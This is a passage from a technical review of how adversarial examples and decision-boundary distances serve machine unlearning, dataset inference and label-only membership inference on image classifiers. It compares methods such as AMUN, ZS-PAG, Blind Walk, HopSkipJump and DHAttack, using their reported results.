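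Borrowed points and FGSM points fail in different ways. Borrowed points lowered test accuracy in every setting, to 83.61% in the worst case, compared with 89.43% for the model's own points. But they did not leave the forgotten images easy to recognise, since the membership score in that worst case was 51.11, closer to chance than PGD's 52.60. Some of the borrowed points presumably don't fool the model being fine-tuned, so they act like the mismatched pairs above. FGSM's points do fool it but are farther away, so they preserve accuracy but leave the forgotten images easier to recognise.

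Smaller changes to the model matter less. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed data in five successive batches, recalculating the adversarial examples after each batch worked slightly better than calculating them all on the original model. Restricting which weights could change mattered about as much as some changes of attack. When AMUN was used to forget half the data without access to the rest, adding SalUn's weight restriction lowered the gap from 2.51 to 2.00, while replacing PGD with FGSM raised it to 3.29.

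### Taking only a label from the attack

Boundary Shrink, a method from 2023, depends less on the quality of its attack. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe it as taking one FGSM step from each image to be forgotten, recording the model's label for the resulting point and discarding the point. It then fine-tunes the model on the original image with that label. The length of the perturbation and how far past the boundary it ends matter only if they change the label, so a more accurate attack offers little benefit.

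The method works better for removing a class than for removing random images, because the aim in that case is to move a whole region of inputs into neighbouring classes. But it seems unstable. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used it to make a model forget half of CIFAR-10 with the remaining data available, test accuracy fell to 50.16% in one comparison and was 94.62% in another, where the model had forgotten almost nothing. The two comparisons used different membership scores, which may have led to different learning rates.

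A better attack probably wouldn't fix this, because the problem seems to come from training on the original image under a wrong label. One of the mismatched pairs above, the original image with its adversarial label, is essentially Boundary Shrink with labels from PGD-50, and it also reduced accuracy.

### Attacking the last layer

*Layer Attack Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and Woo, 2023) removes whole classes and keeps the perturbed point, but attacks the network's internal features instead of the image. Its attack, Partial-PGD, passes an image to be forgotten through every layer except the final classification layer, then perturbs the resulting features until the classification layer assigns another class. Each attack step needs a gradient through only that final layer, which is also the only layer the method retrains.

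A copy of the layer classifies the perturbed features, and the layer learns to give the same answer for the unperturbed ones. Part of the loss uses the copy's label, and the rest uses its probabilities, as in knowledge distillation. Boundary Shrink uses only a label, and Kim and colleagues attribute its instability to this. In their CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy on the forgotten class was between 0.3% and 10.2% after Boundary Shrink and 0% after their own method.

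Kim and colleagues compared Partial-PGD with ordinary PGD on the image and kept the rest of the method the same. The table gives the time taken and the accuracy on test images of the remaining CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on the forgotten class was zero in every case.

| Network | PGD on the image | Partial-PGD | Seconds, PGD | Seconds, Partial-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 92.03% | 92.18% | 14.2 | 3.8 |
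| ResNet-18 | 92.97% | 93.53% | 18.2 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.84% | 93.52% | 44.2 | 7.8 |
| Vision transformer | 78.07% | 81.14% | 237.4 | 25.9 |

Partial-PGD, the attack that used less computation, was at least as good on all four networks and four to nine times as fast. Kim and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, so the 0.15-point difference on VGG16 means little, but the three-point difference on the transformer is harder to dismiss.

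This experiment changes where the attack acts but keeps the attack the same. It does not test FGSM, DeepFool or CW on the features, though their results would probably differ only slightly. If the classification layer is a single linear layer, as in a standard ResNet, the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space, so curvature can't cause errors in any of the attacks.

Another part of the method, a second softmax, mattered more on some networks. Kim and colleagues apply the softmax twice to the copy's outputs, which makes the probabilities more even. On Fashion-MNIST, removing the extra softmax lowered accuracy on the remaining classes from 94.48% to 80.91% for ResNet-50 and from 93.89% to 84.74% for VGG16. The transformer lost less than half a point. The number of probes mattered little. On CIFAR-10, using 500 images of the forgotten class instead of all 5,000 changed accuracy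 on the remaining classes by less than half a point.

Zero accuracy on a class is also an incomplete test of removal, especially for a method that leaves the earlier layers unchanged. In the thesis, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that class-removal methods often fail to reproduce the probabilities that a retrained model gives to the other classes. After removal, a model can stop labeling any ship image "ship" and still give the other classes different probabilities than a model trained without ships would.

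### Standing in for missing data

ZS-PAG, a method by Chen and colleagues, also removes classes, but it assumes that the owner has only the images that the model should forget. Changing the model could damage its accuracy on the other classes, and the owner has no images of those classes to check or correct it with. ZS-PAG uses adversarial examples as substitutes for the missing images. It runs PGD on each image to be forgotten, targeting the class with the second-highest logit, until the model assigns the image to that class.

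It then passes these points through the network and records the features that enter each layer. A matrix decomposition finds the main directions in those features. If the columns of a matrix S hold these directions, the method changes the layer's weights w by

w ← w − ηP∇ℓ, where P = I − SSᵀ.

Here η is the step size and P removes any part of the update that lies along the recorded directions, so the layer's response to inputs along those directions stays the same. If the substitutes' features resemble those of real images from the remaining classes, the model should keep classifying the real images correctly. The method also chooses replacement labels for the forgotten images so that training on the relabeled images is estimated to lower the loss on the substitutes.

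Of these studies, only the one by Chen and colleagues swaps between all four standard attacks. They removed one CIFAR-10 class from a vision transformer and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on remaining classes | Accuracy on forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.80% | 63.97% |
| Retrained | 86.57% | 0.00% |
| ZS-PAG with PGD | 85.47% | 1.40% |
| ZS-PAG with FGSM | 85.43% | 2.00% |
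| ZS-PAG with CW | 84.46% | 0.90% |
| ZS-PAG with DeepFool | 85.49% | 0.72% |

Accuracy on the remaining classes differs between attacks by at most 1.03 points, about the same as the standard deviation for each attack. FGSM nearly matches PGD and DeepFool, and CW, which uses the most computation, has the lowest accuracy. On the forgotten class, the differences are larger than the standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.16 points, and the models forget the class most completely with DeepFool and CW, the two attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. But of the class's 1,000 test images, the FGSM model still recognises only about 20 and the DeepFool model about 7, compared with 640 for the original model.

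Chen and colleagues varied the PGD radius so that between 52% and 99% of the images crossed the boundary, and accuracy on the remaining classes stayed near 85%. The method still works when half of its attacks fail because one class supplies thousands of images, and 100 adversarial examples per remaining class were enough.

Using directions from adversarial examples mattered far more than which attack produced them. In a simplified version of the method on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy on the remaining digits was 80.41% without projection, 95.01% with directions from adversarial examples, and 59.08% with random directions. The gap between the last two is 36 points, compared with one point between attacks, although the network and dataset differ. The choice of replacement labels added another 1.8 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10.

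The choice of attack matters in AMUN but hardly matters in ZS-PAG, probably because they use the adversarial examples differently. AMUN trains on each example, and the example's distance from the forgotten image affects how far the model's confidence on that image has to fall. ZS-PAG uses the examples only to estimate directions in feature space, averaged over many points, so an extra quarter of a margin on each should make little difference. The two studies also use different measures. The ZS-PAG comparison of attacks doesn't include a membership score, the measure on which FGSM did worst in AMUN when the remaining data was unavailable.

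### Checking what an unlearned model still recognises

Probes can also test whether unlearning worked. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, point out that an unlearned model can match a retrained one on the forgotten images and still differ from it nearby. If the unlearned model correctly labels slightly altered copies of a forgotten photograph more often than the retrained model does, it may retain some information about the photograph. They call this residual knowledge and measure it, for an image x with label y, as

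r(x) = (share of altered copies that the unlearned model labels y) ÷ (share that the retrained model labels y).

They average this ratio over the forgotten images. A value above 1 suggests residual knowledge, and a value below 1 suggests that the model has forgotten more than it should.

The paper discusses adversarial perturbations throughout, but its main audit uses Gaussian noise, with 100 random copies of each image. An appendix gives results for other attacks. The audit covered models that had been made to forget half of one CIFAR-10 class, and it found differences that did not appear in the usual scores. On a smaller five-class version of the dataset, one method had an average gap of 3.23, close to the 2.60 of Hsu and colleagues' method, but its ratio stayed above 1. Methods that only fine-tuned on the remaining data left almost as much residual knowledge as there was in the original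 model.

Gaussian noise can reveal only part of the difference between two models. If the boundary is flat and the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each coordinate, a noisy copy of an image crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−m/σ), where m is the image's distance from the boundary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.03, one of the noise levels in the paper, the probability is 16% for a distance of 0.03, 2% for 0.06 and practically zero for 0.2. Croce and Hein found an average distance of about 0.2 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so the noise mostly tests images that are very close to a boundary. An attack on the retrained model could reach its boundary from any image, and the auditor could then check whether the unlearned model still gives the original label there.

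A stronger attack would also find more disagreements unrelated to the forgotten data. Two models both retrained without the forgotten images would still disagree in places, as separately trained networks do. Averaging ratios makes this worse. Suppose one model recognises all the copies of one image and half of the copies of another, and a second model does the reverse. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, although neither model recognises more copies overall. Hsu and colleagues use 1 as the reference value because the ratio of a retrained model to itself is always 1. A second retrained model would be a fairer reference, particularly for an audit that uses attacks.

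They also prove that some disagreement near the forgotten images is unavoidable in high dimensions, even for unlearning methods with a statistical guarantee. But the proof assumes that the inputs lie on a sphere and that the two models agree on at most half of it. Two accurate models agree on far more than half of ordinary images, so the theorem is weak evidence about how often the problem occurs in practice.

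To reduce residual knowledge, Hsu and colleagues fine-tune the model to keep its loss low on the remaining data and raise it on the forgotten images and altered copies of them. They suggest using FGSM or PGD to find copies that the model still recognises, which means running the attack towards the correct label instead of away from it. In their experiments, they saved time by using one copy of each image with Gaussian noise added. On CIFAR-10, the altered copies had about one sixty-seventh of the unaltered images' weight in the loss, so a stronger attack might have changed little at that setting. Their main comparison covers eleven earlier methods but not AMUN, Boundary Shrink, Layer Attack Unlearning or ZS-PAG, so it doesn't show how much residual knowledge remains after unlearning with adversarial examples.

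## Testing whether data was used in training

Classifiers tend to be more confident about the images they were trained on than about new ones, and two kinds of test use this difference. Membership inference tests whether one particular item was in the training set. It is mainly a privacy attack, because learning that someone's record helped train a model for cancer patients reveals that the person has cancer, but it is also a common way to score unlearning. Dataset inference tests whether a model's training drew on a whole set of items, using a statistical test over several of them. A company could use it to show that a rival had stolen its data or its model. If the suspect model returns only labels, the tester can't see its confidence and uses an item's distance from the decision boundary instead.

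### Why training items lie farther from the boundary

Training raises the score of the correct class on each training item, which usually moves the boundary away from it. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, work out the effect for a linear classifier. Each input has some coordinates that determine its label y, which is 1 or −1, and D coordinates of pure Gaussian noise with variance σ². Training passes once over m examples and adds y·x to the weights for each. For a training example j with noise coordinates zⱼ, the noise then contributes

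‖zⱼ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ yᵢyⱼ (zᵢ · zⱼ)

to the score of the correct class. The first term is the example's match with its own trace in the weights and averages Dσ². The second averages zero. A new example has left no trace, so its average score is lower by Dσ². All inputs share the same weights, so a higher score also means a greater distance from the boundary.

But the second term varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about √(mD)·σ². With 900 noise coordinates and 50,000 training examples, the average difference is 900σ² and the standard deviation is about 6,700σ². A guess about whether a single item was in the training set is then right only 52.6% of the time, while a test that averages over the whole training set is almost never wrong. By the same calculation, a test on ten private and ten new items would be right only about 56% of the time. Maini and colleagues got far better results with ten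 items on real networks, so their results must depend on something the linear model leaves out, such as much stronger memorisation.

### MinGD and Blind Walk

In dataset inference, a model's owner starts with private training items and public items of the same kind. The owner measures thirty distances from each item to the model's decision boundary and trains a small network to tell private items from public ones by these distances. The owner then measures the same distances on the suspect model and uses a t-test to compare the small network's average outputs for the two groups. A low p-value counts as evidence of theft, but a high one is inconclusive.

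Maini and colleagues measured the distances in two ways. The first, MinGD, needs full access to the suspect model, which a court might order. It follows gradients from the item towards each class in turn (on CIFAR-100, only the ten most likely classes), in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. It takes steps of a fixed size and stops at the first misclassification or after 500 steps. MinGD is meant to find the nearest point of each class, but it resembles targeted PGD with no radius limit more than CW, because it doesn't try to shorten the perturbation after crossing the boundary.

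Blind Walk needs only labels. It picks a random direction and takes equal steps along it until the label changes, up to 50 steps. It draws ten directions from each of uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, which again gives thirty distances. Testing 100 items takes fewer than 30,000 queries.

The table gives results with ten private items. Each cell contains the effect size (the difference between the two groups' average outputs) and the approximate p-value. The "source" is the owner's own model. The two query thefts train a new model on the source's outputs for other images, and the zero-shot theft uses synthetic images.

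| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, MinGD | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, MinGD | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.838 (10⁻⁴) | 1.823 (10⁻⁴²) | 1.219 (10⁻¹⁶) | 1.967 (10⁻⁴⁴) |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.832 (10⁻⁵) | 1.839 (10⁻²⁷) | 1.047 (10⁻⁷) | 1.423 (10⁻¹⁰) |
| Private data, other architecture | 0.645 (10⁻⁴) | 1.400 (10⁻¹⁰) | 1.016 (10⁻⁶) | 1.471 (10⁻¹⁴) |
| Distilled on private data | 0.586 (10⁻⁴) | 0.778 (10⁻⁵) | 0.362 (10⁻²) | 1.098 (10⁻⁵) |
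| Zero-shot theft | 0.371 (10⁻²) | 0.406 (10⁻²) | 0.466 (10⁻²) | 0.405 (10⁻²) |
| Label-query theft | 0.475 (10⁻³) | 1.006 (10⁻⁴) | 0.270 (10⁻²) | 0.107 (10⁻¹) |
| Logit-query theft | 0.563 (10⁻³) | 1.048 (10⁻⁴) | 0.385 (10⁻²) | 0.184 (10⁻¹) |
| Independent control | 0.103 (1) | −0.397 (0.7) | −0.242 (0.5) | −1.793 (1) |

On CIFAR-10, Blind Walk had a larger effect than MinGD for all seven models derived from the owner's, and more than twice the effect for four of them. On CIFAR-100, Blind Walk had the larger effect for four models and MinGD for the other three. With ten items, Blind Walk was inconclusive on both CIFAR-100 query thefts. Detecting the logit-query theft required 40 private items without access to gradients and 20 with it.

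The p-values make the contrast look larger than it is. Maini and colleagues repeated each test 100 times on random samples and combined the p-values with a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. If one test gave 10⁻⁴⁴ and the other 99 gave 0.01, the harmonic mean would be 10⁻⁴². The effect sizes are a better guide, though they aren't in quite the same units because each method has its own trained network.

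### Average and worst-case margins

It is surprising that Blind Walk, which uses random walks, beats MinGD, which uses a gradient search. If the boundary were flat, Blind Walk would measure the margin multiplied by a random factor, which adds noise and no information, so it couldn't beat an exact search. Either the boundary's shape must matter or MinGD must estimate the margin poorly, and Maini and colleagues suggest both.

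Their first explanation is that the distance to the nearest boundary point is the wrong measure. Even training images have adversarial examples close by, which they picture as small pits around each image. Training might push the boundary back in most directions but leave the pits in place. MinGD would then find the nearest pit, the worst case, while several random walks would mostly miss the pits and measure an average margin. Their second explanation is numerical. If gradients vanish where the model is very confident, MinGD may fail on the items farthest from the boundary.

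The results don't separate these explanations, because both predict that Blind Walk will do best on the source and its close copies. The reversal on CIFAR-100 fits the numerical explanation slightly better, since a thief's model that never saw the private images is probably less confident about them and has more usable gradients. But for the same two query thefts on CIFAR-10, Blind Walk's effect was about twice MinGD's. The methods also have different targets, since MinGD aims at particular classes and Blind Walk stops at any wrong label.

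Counting the MinGD runs that used all 500 steps without crossing the boundary would show how often the search failed. Training the small network on only the shortest Blind Walk distances would show whether the average matters. The most direct test would be to search for the nearest point across the boundary using only labels. If that search did as badly as MinGD, gradients would not be the problem.

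### False alarms and missed copies

The independent control in Maini and colleagues' table was a poor one because, as *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out, it had trained on the same public images that the method used for comparison. Those images should therefore lie unusually far from the control's boundary, which pushes the effect below zero and makes a false alarm look less likely than it is. The control's effect of −1.793 on CIFAR-100 is consistent with this.

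They split the CIFAR training images into halves, trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other, and ran Blind Walk with ten private items. They also trained a thief's model on the owner's full training set using PGD examples. The table gives the average effect and approximate p-value over five runs.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's model, first half | 1.62 (10⁻¹⁸) | 1.80 (10⁻³⁰) |
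| Independent model, second half | 1.14 (10⁻⁸) | 0.32 (10⁻²) |
| Original style of control | −0.29 (0.46) | −0.37 (0.67) |
| Stolen data, adversarial training | 0.12 (0.15) | 0.11 (0.43) |

Blind Walk thus produced both a false positive and a false negative. Using more private items made the false positive more confident, and neither using a larger network nor training it on more data removed the problem. Evading detection reduced the accuracy of the thief's model from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Longer walks did not expose the thief. Blind Walk's perturbations already averaged 0.12 in the L-infinity norm, three times the radius used in the adversarial training.

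The false alarm affects the comparison with MinGD. The independent model had trained on neither the private nor the public images, so membership can't explain why it treated them differently. Yet its effect on CIFAR-10 was 70% as large as the owner's. Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on the same distribution have similar margins, but that doesn't explain why one model treats two sets of unseen images differently. Some other difference between the sets, or in how the experiment handled them, seems to be involved. Blind Walk's lead on CIFAR-10 could come partly from being more sensitive to that difference. This is less of a concern on CIFAR-100, where the independent model's effect was 18% of the owner's.

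Szyller and colleagues tested only Blind Walk, so MinGD may or may not have the same fault. A method with a smaller effect on stolen models would still be preferable if its effect on independent ones were close to zero. False alarms also don't always occur. In one of Maini and colleagues' tests on SVHN, a model trained only on a supplementary set of house numbers, and so on neither of the two sets being compared, had an effect of −0.172 and a p-value of 0.31.

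### Membership inference from labels alone

Deciding about one item is harder, because there is no average to smooth out the noise. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, start from logistic regression, where the distance to the boundary is

distance = log(p/(1 − p)) / ‖w‖,

with p the probability of the predicted class. In the two-dimensional example, the log-odds at (3, 4) are 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, which gives the familiar distance of 4. An exact distance therefore contains the same information as the probability, even if the model returns only labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected this to hold roughly for deep networks. They call an item a member if its estimated L2 distance exceeds a threshold, and they give misclassified items a distance of zero.

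They compared three estimates of the distance. The first was CW, which needs full access to the model and served as the ideal. The second was HopSkipJump, which starts from a random image with the wrong label and bisects towards the original until it reaches the boundary. It then estimates the boundary's orientation from the labels of slightly perturbed copies, takes a step, bisects again and repeats. The third and simplest method adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to many copies of the original and counts how many keep their label.

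On a CIFAR-10 network trained on 2,500 images, HopSkipJump matched both CW and the best attack that used the model's probabilities after about 2,500 queries per item. The noise test did better than HopSkipJump with fewer than 300 queries and worse with many queries. *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* (2021) relies on the agreement between HopSkipJump and CW and uses only HopSkipJump in its experiments.

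How far these estimates can differ depends on what a tester could achieve without any of them. The simplest attack calls every correctly classified item a member. If half the items tested are members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

On CIFAR-100, this attack was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 88.0% for HopSkipJump and 88.1% for the model's probabilities, so a better distance estimate could add only a few points. Noise alone sometimes added far more on data other than images. With 10,000 queries per item, it raised accuracy from 67.1% to 87.4% on shopping records, slightly above the 86.1% from the probabilities, and from 72.1% to 89.2% on location data. It did not improve accuracy on census records.

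These results don't fit well with the idea that an average margin is generally better. Given enough queries, the search for the nearest point beat random noise, the reverse of what Maini and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The agreement between HopSkipJump and CW also suggests that CW had no serious trouble with gradients, though it uses logit differences and may be steadier than MinGD. Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict. Blind Walk passes thirty separate distances to a trained network, while the noise test reduces its results to a single count. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also used small training sets, which their networks overfitted badly.

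Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured distances to the decision boundary with HopSkipJump and with QEBA, a similar attack that estimates the boundary's orientation with fewer queries. On their most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. Measuring distance in L1, L2 or L-infinity made little difference. On another CIFAR-10 network, the AUC (here, the probability that a random member has a larger distance than a random non-member) was 0.897, 0.896 and 0.903 respectively. Counting the changed pixels instead gave a lower AUC of 0.741.

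The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, so members of the training set might only seem farther from the boundary because attacks work less well on them. Li and Zhang checked this with certified radii, which are lower bounds on the distance. The average radius was larger for members in 23 of 24 combinations of network and dataset, so the difference seems to be real.

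They also report that HopSkipJump was already useful after 131 queries, when its probes were still far from the nearest boundary point. Its AUC on the overfitted CIFAR-10 network was then 0.823, and it stopped improving after about 2,500 queries. But the simplest attack, which uses one query, had an AUC of 0.815 on the same network, so most of the early success probably came from misclassified images rather than from rough estimates of distance to the boundary.

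### Runs that end at different classes

HopSkipJump starts from a random image, which can affect the result. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, ran it ten times on each of 200 correctly classified images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and called a distance stable if its standard deviation was below a tenth of its mean. Only 136 of the CIFAR-10 images and 82 of the CIFAR-100 images had stable distances. Stability was closely tied to whether all ten runs ended in the same class. When they did, the distance was stable for 92 of 93 CIFAR-10 images and 37 of 38 CIFAR-100 images. When they did not, it was stable for 44 of 107 and 45 of 162.

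HopSkipJump searches locally, so a run that starts from a picture of a truck tends to find the nearest image the model classifies as a truck, even if one it classifies as a ship is closer. Xu therefore started a separate run from an image of each other class and dropped the classes with the longest distances as the search went on. This method came within 10% of the shortest known distance for 199 of 200 images, compared with 107 for ordinary HopSkipJump. Running every class to the end succeeded on all 200 but used far more queries.

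The better distances hardly improved membership inference. The table gives the AUC and the share of members found when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of non-members. All the images are correctly classified, so the simplest attack would have an AUC of 0.5. A relative distance is an image's distance minus the average distance of copies of it shifted by one pixel. These copies stand in for similar images outside the training set.

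| Membership score | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-100 AUC | Members found, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump distance | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.8% |
| Distance with several targets | 0.638 | 0.681 | 1.2% |
| Relative HopSkipJump distance | 0.665 | 0.729 | 1.8% |
| Relative distance with several targets | 0.715 | 0.723 | 4.0% |

Finding shorter distances raised the AUC by 0.009 on each dataset, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 images. Switching to relative distances raised it by 0.036 and 0.057. On CIFAR-10, making both changes raised the AUC by more than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because subtracting one unstable distance from another compounds their errors. There was no such extra gain on CIFAR-100.

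The scores are also much lower than earlier ones. When Xu included misclassified images, the AUC of ordinary HopSkipJump on the same CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.629 to 0.698. Earlier comparisons of distance estimates included such images. All the estimates treat these images the same way, so their results may look more similar than the distances justify.

### Comparing an image's distance across models

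Some images are easy to classify and lie far from the boundary whether or not the model was trained on them. A single distance threshold for all images therefore misclassifies easy images from outside the training set as training data, however accurate the distances are. Recent methods instead estimate how far each image would lie from the boundary of a model that was not trained on it.

Peng, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, do this with one query to the model under test. They train several models of their own on similar data and use some of them to generate an adversarial example, stopping the attack as soon as the other models' confidence in the correct class falls below a chosen level. The perturbation should then be just large enough to fool a model that had not trained on the image. If the model under test still gives the correct label, they conclude that the image was in its training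 set.

One comparison on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 measured each method's highest precision, the share of flagged items that really were members, among settings that found more than 1% of the members. Precision was 61.3% for Gaussian noise with about 700 queries, 64.5% for HopSkipJump and 71.4% for QEBA with about 6,000 queries each, and 96.2% for OSLO. QEBA, the better of the two searches, beat noise by about ten points. OSLO beat QEBA by another 25, but it had the advantage of extra data and models, which it needs and the searches don't.

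*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DHAttack, which moves each image in equal steps towards one fixed image, such as a completely white one, instead of searching for the nearest point on the decision boundary. It records the distance at which the label changes. It then does the same on several models that had not trained on the image and fits a normal distribution to their distances. The membership score is the share of that distribution below the distance on the model under test.

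Such a crude distance can work because much of its error cancels when two models are compared on the same image. On a linear score, the distance to the boundary in a given direction is proportional to the gap between the top two logits. If two models have the same gradient, the ratio of their distances therefore equals the ratio of their gaps in any direction. Suppose the model under test has its boundary at 3a + 4b = 5 and a comparison model has its boundary at 3a + 4b = 10. From (3, 4), the shortest distances are 4 and 3. Along the diagonal towards (−1, 0), they are 4.04 and 3.03. The ratio is 4/3 in both cases. Real models have different gradients, so the error cancels only partly, and this cancellation does not occur when two different images are compared.

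A search for the nearest point can also mislead if it ends too early. In an example from Li and colleagues, 500 queries wrongly placed a member closer to the boundary than a non-member, at normalised distances of 0.426 and 0.570. After 2,000 queries the distances were 0.387 and 0.115, so the member was correctly placed farther away. Measuring the distance towards the fixed image gave the correct order after ten queries. In some tests, DHAttack found more than ten times as many members as earlier methods at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, using 5 to 30 queries per image. But DHAttack changes both the distance and the score, and Xu's results suggest that the score accounts for much of the gain.

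*XposedMIA* (late 2026) describes the number of queries per item as the limitation shared by attacks that estimate boundary distance. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (late 2026) infers membership from a device's power use. Its label-only baseline is a fixed-direction distance modelled on DHAttack, chosen because it needs fewer queries than a search for the shortest perturbation.
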